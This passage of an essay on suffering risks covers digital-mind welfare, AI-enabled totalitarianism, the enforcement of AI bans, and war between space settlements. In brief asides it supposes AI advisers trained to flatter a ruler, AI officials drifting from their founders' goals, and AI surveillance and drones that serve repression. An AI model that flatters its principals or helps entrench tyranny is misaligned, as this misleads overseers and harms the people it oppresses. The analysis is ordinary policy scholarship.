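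In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines how bad such a life could be by comparing the worker to somebody running on a steep treadmill, with a pounding heart and aching muscles, whose next break is decades away and will also be the moment of death. Bostrom does not claim that emulated work would be like this, and he warns against assuming that such workers would feel as we would in their place. He also considers a future in which competition removes consciousness altogether because unconscious programs are cheaper. Such an economy would be a sad waste if nobody remained to enjoy it, but it would contain no suffering.

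The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he expects most emulated workers to be copies of a few hundred unusually productive people and to earn barely enough to keep running. But they would live in comfortable virtual offices without hunger or disease, and most would like their work, because employers would copy people who like working. An employer could also save a worker who had just come back from a good holiday and run a new copy from that saved state each day, so that every working day began with a rested and cheerful mind. Many people would find it disturbing that each copy ends in the evening, but that objection is separate from the one about the treadmill.

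Hanson's case depends on productivity and well-being coinciding, because the market selects only for productivity. Competition will fill the economy with the most productive state of mind, whether that is calm absorption or slight panic. Suppose anxious copies produce 1% more per dollar than contented ones, and employers expand each group in proportion to what it produces. If the groups start out equal in size, the anxious one will be about 21,000 times larger after a thousand rounds. When humans settle space slowly, selection has little effect because their values drift between rounds. Emulations would not drift in this way, because copies are exact and a round could take a day.

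Whether emulated workers would suffer probably depends on their job. Frightened people are bad at research and diplomacy, so emulated scientists may well have decent lives. History is less encouraging about simpler work, since slavery and chicken breeding both stayed profitable despite the misery they caused. Owners could also edit emulations, for example to weaken boredom or the wish to quit. Some might remove pain out of kindness, but owners who cared only about profit wouldn't do so unless it made them money.

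Emulated workers would also have to compete with other AI. Machine-learning systems don't have to simulate a whole human brain, and they may feel nothing. If relinquishment allows general AI up to roughly human level, few companies may want an emulated lawyer. Hanson's economy of emulated workers is more likely under a stricter ban that allows only narrow AI but fails to cover emulation.

### Simulations for research and play

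Researchers would have good reason to run many emulations, because one of the main hopes for the technology is to test treatments for brain diseases quickly. Testing a thousand drugs at ten doses on a hundred emulated patients would take a million runs. Tests of painkillers or antidepressants would require emulated patients who are in pain or depressed. This suffering would have a humane purpose, and the people causing it might sincerely regard the tests as an alternative to experiments on animals.

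Play could involve even more minds, with less supervision. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that within days of the release of the male fly's wiring map, people had connected it to the games *Doom* and *Minecraft* and tried to make it trade cryptocurrency. One worried commenter thought they were torturing a virtual fly. Mineault replies that the simulations are not conscious, and that in most of the demonstrations he could check, other software performed much of the task. The map gives the number of connections between neurons but leaves out their exact strength and timing. He is very likely right about these flies, but the episode shows how people might treat a more complete brain map, since anyone could download this one and use it without asking an ethics committee.

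If a billion people each played a game with a hundred characters who could feel, there would be a hundred billion such characters. The main reason to doubt this would happen is that a game only needs characters to act hurt, and characters without feelings can do that using fewer resources. Large numbers of suffering characters are likely only if feeling comes with realistic behaviour, or if cruel players want characters who really suffer.

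### How many minds could a stock of chips run?

The table describes a hypothetical world in which ten million AI chips run only digital minds, at the speed of a living brain. Each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and has 288 gigabytes of memory, as much as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra. An AI system is assumed to need 10¹⁵ operations a second, which Caviola and Saad report as a figure for the human brain, and to fit in one chip's memory. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A human has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse, so the last row multiplies the mouse figures by 1,200.

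| Kind of mind | Number that processing speed allows | Number that memory allows |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 10 million | 10 million |
| Emulated mouse | 100 million | 1.4 to 2.9 million |
| Emulated human | 80,000 | 1,200 to 2,400 |

The smaller number in each row is the limit. Emulated humans would therefore be scarce on today's hardware, mainly for lack of memory. AI systems could be thousands of times more numerous, and the table may understate this because many copies of an AI model can share one set of stored parameters.

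The number of digital minds could grow even if the number of chips stayed fixed. If the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms also applied to running minds, the same chips that run the ten million AI systems could run 2.4 billion after five years. That pace could not last forever, but a few more years of it would be enough for digital minds to outnumber humanity.

Even billions of minds are far from astronomical. The earlier estimate for all past vertebrate life on Earth was 5 × 10²³ years. Newberry's assumptions for digital minds, 20 watts each and 1% of the available sunlight, allow about 9 × 10¹³ of them on Earth at once. If all of them suffered, and each year of their suffering counted the same as a year of a wild fish's life, they would need almost six billion years to match the past total. Gloor's rule that s-risks by action require space settlement is therefore more plausible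 for digital minds than it first seemed. The rule would fail if digital minds suffered vastly more than a fish does, or if engineers could run them on a tiny fraction of the power a brain uses. Both are possible, and a human-like mind in constant torment would surely be much worse off than the average fish.

The limit would not apply in space, where settlers could run about 2 × 10²³ such minds on 1% of the Sun's light. These would match all past vertebrate life in less than three years and exceed it a thousandfold in about 2,600. If only one mind in a thousand suffered, reaching that thousandfold total of suffering minds would take 2.6 million years, still a small part of the Sun's remaining life. Digital minds are therefore potentially the largest source of suffering in the baseline, although they are also the source most likely to involve no suffering at all.

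### What companies and legislators have done

The fourth condition might not hold if owners care about their digital minds. Caviola and Saad found in 2025 that Anthropic was the only leading AI company to have publicly acknowledged that current AI development might produce digital minds. It had started a research programme on the welfare of its models and published a welfare assessment of one of them. Later that year, it let some models end conversations with persistently abusive users and promised to keep the parameters of its released models. These steps are cheap, which is a point in their favour while nobody knows whether the models can benefit, but they don't show what a company would do if treating its models well doubled its costs.

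Digital minds have almost no legal protection. Caviola and Saad knew of no government with a plan for their arrival. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI systems as legal persons. These laws need not rule out protection from cruelty, since animals are not legal persons either, but they indicate that legislators were more concerned about AI systems gaining legal status than about their being mistreated. Sanders and Casar's bill defines superintelligence without referring to feelings, but its definition is broad enough to cover many of the systems that might have them.

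### How different bans would affect the number of minds

A limit on AI capability, such as the one in the Future of Life Institute's statement, doesn't restrict the number of copies and may even increase it. A company that can't build a more capable system can still get more work done by running more copies of the permitted one, so it could spend money on copies that it would otherwise have spent on capability. If systems at the permitted level can suffer, there might be more of them under such a limit than in a future where a few very capable systems did the same work.

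A cap on total computing power would limit both larger systems and additional copies, because they need the same chips. It would have to cover the computers that run minds as well as those that train them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues caps computation only for training, but one existing model can be copied a million times without further training. The treaty's inspectors might notice a large population of digital minds, but they would not be instructed to look for one. Its limits on research into better algorithms might help more, because they would slow growth in the number of minds each chip can run.

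A rule that allows only narrow AI would leave emulation legal unless the drafters thought to include it.

In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. The ban would cover suffering systems of any level of intelligence, including an emulated mouse. It could in principle permit a superintelligence that felt nothing, so anyone worried about both suffering and uncontrollable machines would need a second ban. Fernandez and colleagues recommend a milder rule, that nobody should build conscious AI on purpose. The median guess in the 2025 survey was that only 37% of digital minds would be created intentionally, and if that is right, this rule would not cover most of them.

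The same participants mildly favoured a moratorium on digital minds until 2040, setting aside whether anyone could enforce it. Their median rating was 5 out of 7, and only 8 of 65 considered it bad. Supporters wanted time to learn how to recognise digital minds and give them good lives. The best objection was that computers will keep improving during the pause. If the number of minds that the world's chips could run doubled every two years, it would be 128 times as large after a 14-year moratorium, and the first mistake could affect all of those minds. That objection is much weaker against a permanent ban, or against a pause that also limits chips.

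Enforcement is the harder problem, because nobody can test whether a program feels anything. A regulator could forbid particular designs, such as detailed emulations of mammals, which inspectors could recognise by their data and memory requirements. General AI has no such marker, so a regulator would have to either block systems that probably feel nothing or risk permitting billions that can feel.

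## Lasting totalitarian rule

A ban on superintelligence, or on programs that suffer, needs governments to enforce it, and governments have caused some of the worst suffering in history. The cruellest were mostly *totalitarian*, meaning they tried to control nearly every part of life to remake the people they ruled, whereas an ordinary dictator mainly wants obedience. Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, reports that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, including about 65 million in Mao's China, 25 million under the Nazis and 20 million in the Soviet Union. He thinks the rulers needed only a small part of this brutality to stay in power and used most of it to change people who did not want to change.

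### How such regimes have ended

Caplan starts from a list in George Orwell's novel *1984* of the ways a ruling group can fall: foreigners conquer it, the masses revolt, a discontented middle group takes over, or the rulers lose the will to govern.

Conquest ended Nazi rule after less than thirteen years, and a Vietnamese invasion ended Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia after less than four. Caplan sees every reason to think Hitler would have ruled for life if he had started fewer wars, because he faced no serious opposition at home.

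Revolts have rarely succeeded against rulers who are willing to shoot. Stalin and Mao were very secure in power while millions of their subjects starved, and conditions were comparatively good when reforms later began in their countries. The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell within days in December 1989, but the army had changed sides.

Totalitarian regimes usually weakened when a new leader took over. Khrushchev, who followed Stalin, released most of the slave labourers and killed far fewer people. Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives soon after Mao's death. Gorbachev began moderate reforms but lost control of them, and the Soviet Union collapsed. In each case, the new leader was unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain the old system.

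Caplan thinks senior officials in totalitarian states lost faith in their own system mainly because they could see that people in neighbouring free countries were richer and happier. A regime can avoid this by cutting itself off, as North Korea has done under three generations of one family since 1948. But an isolated country learns little from others and falls behind, until its neighbours can overthrow it with little risk.

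This theory rests on very few cases. Caplan himself counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one data point.

### A world without rivals

A totalitarian world state would be fairly stable because its officials would have no free country to envy, and nobody outside could conquer it if it stagnated. Stagnation might even help, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid changes that threaten us". A few totalitarian blocs, like the three in *1984*, would also be fairly stable as long as none fell far behind the others.

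Caplan expects a world state, if one ever forms, to grow over centuries out of peaceful mergers like the European Union. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, but that the danger is that it might decay later, when no free country is left to put pressure on it.

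Technology could solve the succession problem more directly. Brain scans might expose secret sceptics in the ruling party, and genetic tests might keep independent thinkers out of it. Drugs could make people docile. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine could have kept them healthy indefinitely. Some of these methods would make tyranny less violent, since a ruler has less reason to terrorise people who already want to obey.

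Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He also gave conditional estimates.

| Condition | Chance of a lasting totalitarian world government |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality is cheap, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening is cheap, and governments regulate it extensively | 10% |
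| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

He repeated the 5% estimate in a post for Econlib (2008) and admits that it involves guesswork. His conditional estimates are more informative because they show that nearly all of the risk he describes comes from countries merging. If a single world state has a 25% chance of turning into a lasting tyranny and the overall risk is only 5%, the chance of a single world state can be at most 20%. Someone who thinks a world state is much less likely than that should lower the 5% estimate.

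### What AI offers a ruler

Caplan doubted that better surveillance would make totalitarian regimes last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet Union had little need for better surveillance, because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year kept people afraid.

AI surveillance would still make a world regime more practical, because human watchers are expensive and sometimes disloyal. In 1989 the Stasi, the East German secret police, had about 91,000 employees and roughly 180,000 informers for 16 million people, or one watcher for every 60. At that rate, ten billion people would need about 170 million watchers.

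In the Chinese region of Xinjiang, software already does part of this work. Police there combine camera footage, checkpoint records and phone data in a system that picks out people to investigate. According to a government document that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and detained another 706 as criminals. Language models were of little use then, but today's models could also read what everyone writes and summarise it for the police.

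There is some evidence that such tools work. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after political unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests.

Companies in free countries collect similar information for other reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, from July 2026, notes that OpenAI had banned a user over descriptions of gun violence months before that user killed eight people in Canada. About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities, and the company decided not to. Most people would have wanted the company to alert them, but a government could also order it to search the same records for people planning to protest.

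Replacing soldiers may be even more valuable to a ruler than watching civilians. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to reverse Gorbachev's reforms, but troops would not storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed in three days. Armed drones under the plotters' control might have changed the outcome. Drones don't need to be smarter than people to fire on a crowd, so relinquishment would not rule them out. The ruler would still depend on engineers to maintain the drones, but would need far fewer engineers than soldiers, and AI could do much of their work.

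The ruler would still have to find secret sceptics among senior officials. AI could search years of their speech and messages for signs of doubt. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 officials are secret reformers, and that the system flags 90% of them and 5% of the loyal officials. It would catch 90 reformers along with about 5,000 loyal officials. A ruler as ruthless as Stalin might accept punishing them all, but ten reformers would remain, and one reformer, Gorbachev, was enough to undo the Soviet regime. Ambitious officials would also learn which opinions to fake.

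AI might also help totalitarian rulers get accurate information. People in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, which is partly why Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An AI adviser might report bad news more readily because it has no family for the ruler to threaten. But if its developers are afraid of the ruler, they may train it to flatter him, and censorship may limit the information it receives.

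Many governments might want these tools. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group, reported in 2025 that the world had 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024. Autocracies outnumbered democracies for the first time in over twenty years, and 72% of people lived in them. Hardly any of these autocracies are totalitarian, and none is close to ruling the world. The figures mainly show that one can't rely on democracy to keep spreading for the next thousand years.

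### Would it be suffering on an astronomical scale?

If a world regime oppressed ten billion people at a time for a thousand years, and they lived 75 years on average, about 130 billion people would live under it, slightly more than the 100 billion or so who have ever lived. This would probably be the worst thing people had ever done to one another, but it would not vastly exceed all past suffering, even counting only humans. To oppress a thousand times as many people as have ever lived, the regime would have to last about 750,000 years, some sixty times as long as people have farmed.

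Sotala and Gloor's definition requires counting animals, which makes the threshold far higher. The table uses the earlier rough estimate that wild vertebrates have lived 5 × 10²³ years in total. It assumes that every subject suffers and that a year of this suffering counts the same as a year of a wild fish's life. The third row assumes ten billion people for each Earth's worth of sunlight, and the digital figures assume, as before, 20 watts per mind and 1% of the light.

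| Subjects | Number at one time | Time to match all past vertebrate life | Time to exceed it a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on Earth | 10¹⁰ | 50 trillion years | 50 quadrillion years |
| Digital minds on Earth | 9 × 10¹³ | 6 billion years | 6 trillion years |
| People across the Solar System | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 25,000 years | 25 million years |
| Digital minds across the Solar System | 2 × 10²³ | Under 3 years | 2,600 years |

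Readers who consider a year in a labour camp a thousand times worse than a year of a fish's life can use the third column as the time needed for a thousandfold excess. But most people living under a tyranny are not in camps. Around 1950, the Soviet camps and colonies held about 2.5 million prisoners, a little over 1% of the population.

A totalitarian regime that ruled only people on Earth could not plausibly cause an s-risk. Even if it lasted for the billion years that the planet may remain habitable, a year of a subject's life would have to be as bad as 50 million fish years. To cause an s-risk, a tyranny would almost certainly have to spread into space, create digital subjects, or both. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes a state that denies AI systems any rights and makes them suffer in pursuit of national goals. If such a state filled the Solar System, it could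 pass the thousandfold mark in a few millennia.

Caplan's reasons for expecting stability do not apply very well to a regime that expands into space. His most durable regime has no rivals and avoids change, but settling space is one of the biggest changes a society can make, and each distant settlement could become a free country that officials envy. A government could still control settlements inside the Solar System fairly closely, but it could control hardly any around other stars. A cautious tyrant might forbid people to leave Earth at all, which would keep the regime too small to be an s-risk.

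A lasting regime could also cause astronomical suffering without being especially cruel to its citizens. If it settled the Solar System, kept farming animals there and made it a crime to criticise the farms, people would be less likely to correct this moral mistake. The regime could therefore preserve suffering that an open society would eventually end. It could equally well preserve a ban on animal farming, but it would be unwise to count on this.

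### Could a regime last that long?

Even very good control over succession would not make a regime permanent. If a new leader takes over every 25 years, there will be 40 successions in a thousand years. If each has a 99.9% chance of producing another committed totalitarian, the regime has a 96% chance of surviving them all. Over a million years there would be 40,000 successions, and its chance of surviving would be practically zero. The brain scans and genetic tests that Caplan describes might keep a tyranny in power for a thousand years, but lasting millions of years would require almost perfect control over succession.

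Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can, would make such perfection feasible. Their argument has three steps:

- *Preserve the goals.* People reinterpret constitutions and scriptures, and the original authors aren't there to object. A computer could store a mind that understands the founders' goals, whether an AI system or an emulation, and error correction could keep the copy exact. Later officials could consult it whenever they disagreed.
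- *Staff the institutions.* AI officials would not grow old, and their makers could test them thoroughly. If one began to drift from the founders' goals, the others could replace it with a fresh copy.
- *Keep out interference.* The institution would need enough power to defeat any rival, and enough copies of everything in enough places to survive disasters.

They concluded that such an institution could probably pursue almost any goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

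The argument requires only AGI, so it still applies in a future without superintelligence. Most of it would fail if only narrow AI were allowed. The regime could store its founding texts but not a mind that could apply them to new cases, and people would have to fill the important offices, so the problem of succession would return. If brain emulation were still allowed, however, an emulated dictator would not have to age, and loyal followers could restore a saved copy whenever the current one softened.

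If relinquishment permits general AI up to human level, all three steps may be possible, but each is harder than it would be with superintelligence. The regime would need AI officials that stayed loyal in situations their makers had never imagined, and current methods for making AI reliable fall far short of that. If every official were a copy of the same system, they would all share its mistakes. Human-level AI might also miss dangers that a superintelligence would foresee, and many of these would arise over a million years.

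The third step creates a further problem, because a regime run by human-level AI would be vulnerable to anyone who built a more intelligent system. To stay in power, it would have to keep enforcing relinquishment itself. If it failed, its subjects' fate would depend on the new superintelligence's goals, and they might end up better or worse off.

Giving up superintelligence makes a permanent tyranny less likely but still possible. A ban that also covered human-level AI and brain emulation would reduce the risk much further, but it would also mean giving up many useful things.

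### Malevolent leaders

How bad such a regime would be depends heavily on who founds it. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) focuses on four personality traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. *Machiavellianism* is a readiness to manipulate and deceive people for one's own benefit. *Narcissism* is an inflated sense of one's importance and a constant need for admiration. *Psychopathy* combines boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy or guilt, and *sadism* is pleasure in other people's pain. The traits tend to occur together, and most people have some of them slightly. Althaus and Baumann are concerned with the few people who have them very strongly, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao.

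The most dangerous people are cruel, grandiose and free of guilt, but patient rather than impulsive. They will probably stay out of prison and never see a psychiatrist. Psychologists mostly study psychopaths in prisons, so they know least about this group.

Such people have an advantage in gaining power because they want it more than others do and lie well. Where the rule of law has broken down, anyone reluctant to betray or murder a rival is at a serious disadvantage. Such people can also be hard to recognise. Churchill remarked that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong to trust Stalin.

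A regime with many successions would give such people many chances to take power. Suppose that one person in a hundred is malevolent in this sense and that such people are ten times as likely as others to reach the top. About 9% of leaders would then be malevolent, and the chance of at least one in 40 successions would be 98%. In the past, the damage ended when the leader died, but with life extension or emulation, the first such leader could rule indefinitely. Althaus and Baumann consider this a significant s-risk because nobody would be left to restrain a sadistic ruler. Their imagined dictator has AGI and an uploaded mind, both of which might be allowed under relinquishment.

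Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm, which suggests that a dictator's personality matters a lot. But historians may be quicker to see malevolence in leaders who did great harm, and power itself can make people worse. Althaus and Baumann concede that fanatical ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than leaders' personalities. They focus on personality partly because tens of millions of people already work against dangerous ideologies or for political stability.

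Althaus and Baumann's remedies include personality tests that a clever liar could not fake, which might one day be used to screen candidates for high office. If parents begin to select embryos for personality, they also suggest avoiding embryos with the highest genetic scores for the dark traits. They recognize that a government could use the same technique against rebelliousness by calling it an "antisocial tendency". Caplan's estimates reflect this problem, rising from 3% if parents control the screening to 10% if governments do.

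### Would enforcing a ban bring tyranny closer?

Caplan warns that exaggerated fear of a catastrophe could lead countries to unite against it, which could make totalitarian rule possible. 80,000 Hours notes that totalitarians could capture institutions created to control dangerous technology, although it does not consider such outcomes very likely. Relinquishment is an obvious candidate for this kind of risk, since it would have to cover the whole world and last indefinitely.

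How much monitoring a ban on superintelligence requires depends on what someone would need to break it. If one person could build a superintelligence on a laptop, governments might have to make everyone wear a camera and microphone, with AI watching for suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person a year, covering eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion annually, roughly 1% of the world's income. Any government that took over such a system would have a nearly ideal instrument of repression. But if building a superintelligence requires an enormous data centre, governments could enforce the ban without monitoring people's homes.

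Astral Codex Ten argues that AI is currently much closer to the second case. It defends the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence, under which chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Data centres would also publish the size of their training runs, and eventually either the United States or China could halt the chips remotely. The US already regulates the makers and sellers of addictive medicines such as Xanax in much the same way without becoming a police state. Astral Codex Ten guesses that the chip industry is now more heavily regulated than about 50% of US industries, and that the rules would raise this to about 95%.

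Ordinary computers are a poor way around such rules for now. An H100 chip costs about $40,000, which is too expensive for a phone. Secretly training a leading model would take an estimated 5 to 10% of the world's phones and personal computers, and the largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of leading runs.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, even under pessimistic assumptions, countries could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, though some would need major investment first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways of locating chips. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately if governments let them in, while chips that report their own location would need special mechanisms.

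The reply works well for the delay until 2040 that it defends. Permanent relinquishment is more difficult because building a superintelligence keeps getting cheaper. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30% a year. If that trend and the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms both continued for ten years, a superintelligence that would cost $100 billion to train today would cost about $50,000. Inspecting data centres would then be no use, and a government determined to keep the ban might inspect everything else.

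To avoid this, a permanent ban would have to stop the trends themselves. Freezing chip technology would be expensive, but it would not require watching ordinary people, because only a few factories make advanced chips. If there were so many consumer chips that they threatened to undermine the plan, the AI Futures Project would also redesign them so that they can't train AI, or limit their production.

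Stopping research is a greater threat to freedom. Scher and colleagues would forbid work that leads towards superintelligence, but an algorithm can be written in a notebook, and scientists can use existing AI models to look for better ones. Inspectors might therefore want to read what people ask those models. The AI Futures Project wants AI companies to keep no records of consumers' conversations. It may be hard to maintain both this privacy and a research ban for centuries.

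Governments could also abuse a more modest plan. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from training new models that anyone can download. To compensate, it would require them to publish their research so that many companies in several countries could build comparable systems. Astral Codex Ten concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban without the publication requirement. But an unregulated race might also concentrate power, since a single company or government could win it.

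Caplan's estimates give a rough idea of how much a treaty could raise the risk. He puts the risk at only 0.1% if the number of countries never falls, and a treaty doesn't itself reduce that number. But if enforcement made a world state ten percentage points more likely, his estimate of 25% under a world state would add about 2.5 points to the overall risk of 5%. Most of the added tyrannies would be confined to Earth, so they would be terrible but not astronomical in scale.

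The form of enforcement therefore matters more than the number of inspectors. If independent countries inspect one another and several of them can halt the chips, there will still be rivals like those that helped end earlier tyrannies. If a single world agency has its own police and is the only body that can halt the chips, whoever captures the agency will have no rivals left.

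## War and deliberate cruelty between settlements

Many independent settlements would make it harder for one tyranny to rule everywhere, but the settlements could also fight each other. In 2018 the philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, argued that war in space would be so hard to prevent that people should delay settling it as long as possible. The argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, so if Torres is right, wars between settlements should be expected even in futures without it.

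### Torres's argument

Torres made the case in the journal *Futures* and summarised it in an essay for Nautilus. It has four steps:

1. *Settlers diverge.* Different environments would push their evolution in different directions, and people who redesigned their own bodies and brains would change much faster. Languages, religions and governments would diverge too. Some groups might eventually be unable to understand others, or might doubt that the others were conscious.
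2. *Divergence destroys trust.* A settlement that can't tell what its neighbour intends will arm itself in case of attack. The neighbour can't tell whether these weapons are for defence, so it arms itself as well. Political scientists call this the *security dilemma*, and it can lead to war even if everyone wants peace.
3. *No government can keep the peace.* Thomas Hobbes thought that people escape this trap by giving a state the power to punish them all. But police must arrive in time to be useful. The star Gliese 581 is about 20 light years away, so a call for help from there would take 20 years to reach Earth, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need another 80 to get there.
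4. *Deterrence fails.* During the Cold War, each side knew that the other could retaliate. A settlement with a great many neighbours might not know which of them had attacked, and a powerful enough first strike could leave nobody to retaliate. A nervous settlement might then attack a peaceful neighbour merely because it could become dangerous later.

Democracies seldom fight each other, and trade may discourage war too, but Torres sees no guarantee that distant settlements will be democratic or have anything to trade.

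Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) reconstructs Torres's argument and finds that it supports only the modest conclusion that settlers could not rule out a catastrophic war. Torres then argues for delaying space settlement by using the *maximin* rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That rule ignores probabilities, and the worst outcome of staying on a crowded Earth is dreadful too. To decide how much war adds to the baseline, we need to know roughly how likely it is and how much suffering it would cause.

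In *Dark skies*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney (2020) expects that people who spread to Mars and the asteroids will form a group of rival states "highly prone to total war", in which Earth will have many disadvantages. He also thinks biological weapons would become more tempting if settlers evolved into separate species, because a germ that kills one species might spare the other. In a review of the book, also titled *Dark Skies* (2023), Bayesian Investor replies that smallpox devastated the Americas even though Europeans and Native Americans were the same species, and that the danger depends more on how fast defences improve.

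Marko Kovic's paper *Risks of space colonization* (2021) discusses both conflict and settlements that adopt terrible values. Such settlements may matter more than war as an s-risk, because a cruel society can last much longer than a battle.

### Is war likely across such distances?

The astronomer Milan Ćirković wrote the most detailed reply to Torres. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (Ćirković, 2019), he first objects to the weapons Torres imagines, some of which could destroy whole galaxies. Pulling the stars of the Milky Way apart would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns. Even then, the stars would take tens of millions of years to separate, giving the enemy plenty of time to respond.

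This rules out that particular weapon, but much smaller ones could destroy a settlement. A 100,000-tonne ship might carry several hundred settlers at a tenth of the speed of light. If it hit a planet at that speed, it would release about ten million megatons of energy, thousands of times the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons. Attackers would not need to slow the ship down, so destroying a settlement this way would take about half as much energy as founding one.

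Ćirković's argument about motives is better. Armies would have to cross enormous distances to fight defenders who know the area and have all their supplies at hand, and desperate defenders could destroy whatever the invaders came for. Anyone who wants more resources could instead go to one of the billions of undefended stars. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a blog post, adds that countries with little contact have little to fight about, which is why Bolivia and Bhutan don't go to war. A commenter on the post cites an estimate that lasers are effective against a target that can dodge only up to about one light-second, which is less than the distance to the Moon.

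Conquest and plunder between stars therefore seem unlikely. An attack out of fear is harder to rule out, because it doesn't have to be profitable. But the attackers would have to destroy every habitat at once, along with any daughter settlements, or the survivors could retaliate. Settlers who spread out across thousands of small habitats would have less to fear, because small habitats, unlike planets, can dodge.

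Ćirković also expects settlers who become non-biological to lose inherited drives such as aggression. This doesn't answer Torres, because the security dilemma arises from fear and affects peaceful people too. His point is also less relevant to a world without superintelligence, where settlers are more likely to remain biological.

Inside the Solar System, by contrast, Deudney notes that powerful lasers might cross the inner part about as quickly as missiles now cross the Earth, so surprise attacks would be feasible. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes his description of the result as "like the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". But governments could also work there, since messages take only minutes or hours. Ćirković accuses Torres of treating the settlement of the Solar System, the galaxy and other galaxies as alike, and he is right that step three fails for the Solar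 System. Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, takes Deudney's warnings of war and tyranny seriously but argues that people may be able to mitigate both.

Ćirković also objects that Torres's reasoning would justify suppressing diversity on Earth, because people here will diverge as well. The comparison is not very close, since Torres's argument requires both diversity and the lack of a common government, and governments can operate on Earth. But the objection does show a drawback of Torres's remedy, which is that somebody would have to stop every group that wanted to leave, perhaps for many centuries.

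Distance protects cruel settlements as well as peaceful ones. If a settlement began torturing people, neighbours 20 light years away would hear about it 20 years later, and they would face all the disadvantages of an attacker if they tried to rescue the victims.

### How much suffering would a war cause?

The table covers a hypothetical war that kills an entire population, with each victim suffering for a month before death. It uses the same population figures as the earlier estimates, including a Milky Way population 100 billion times that of the Solar System. As before, a month of suffering counts the same as a month of a wild fish's life.

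| Victims | Number | Years of suffering | Compared with all past vertebrate life |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on Earth | 10¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁸ | One 600-trillionth |
| People across the Solar System | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | One 300,000th |
| Digital minds across the Solar System | 2 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²² | One 30th |
| People across the Milky Way | 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 300,000 times as much |

A month of war is surely much worse than a month as a fish, but it would have to be 300 million times worse for a quick war among the people of the Solar System to cause a thousand times the past total of suffering. A war that killed everybody in the galaxy would easily exceed that amount, but it might add little to the suffering already there. If one person in a thousand lives in misery in peacetime, and lives last 75 years, the average person has 27 days of misery. A month-long war would therefore add roughly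 as much misery as one generation has in peacetime, and there would be no later generations.

War would be a large part of the baseline only if it lasted or had lasting effects. Torres predicts that civilisations will live in "perpetual anxiety" between wars. That would be unpleasant, but most people led fairly normal lives during the Cold War despite the danger of nuclear attack. Forced labour would be worse. A settlement that treated its digital workers well might fear that a crueller enemy would outproduce it, and could abandon its standards for as long as the rivalry lasted. Conquest could have similar effects if the winners kept the losers alive and exploited them.

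Ćirković (2022) objects on different grounds in *The nutshell kings*, claiming that the worry about suffering in space depends on *negative utilitarianism*, the view that reducing suffering matters most or is all that matters, which few philosophers hold. Kovic does argue explicitly from a weakly negative utilitarian view, but the worry in general doesn't depend on one. Gottlieb points out that every moral theory gives people some reason to promote welfare, and nobody has to be a utilitarian to object to torture. Torres even uses a settlement of extreme negative utilitarians as an example of the danger, since they might try to end all suffering by killing everyone who can suffer.

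The objection affects what people should do about the risk, but not the size of the baseline. Tomasik puts the chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%. This estimate compares only amounts of suffering, so somebody who also values happiness could accept it and still favor settling space.

### Disasters that could end a galaxy

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, JordanStone (2025) argues that the more star systems people settle, the more likely they are to destroy them all. Nuclear war or an asteroid can ruin only one planet, but a few other disasters could spread from star to star. Somebody might release self-replicating machines that hunt down civilisations, or trigger *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical change in the basic state of empty space that would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy all matter in its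 path.

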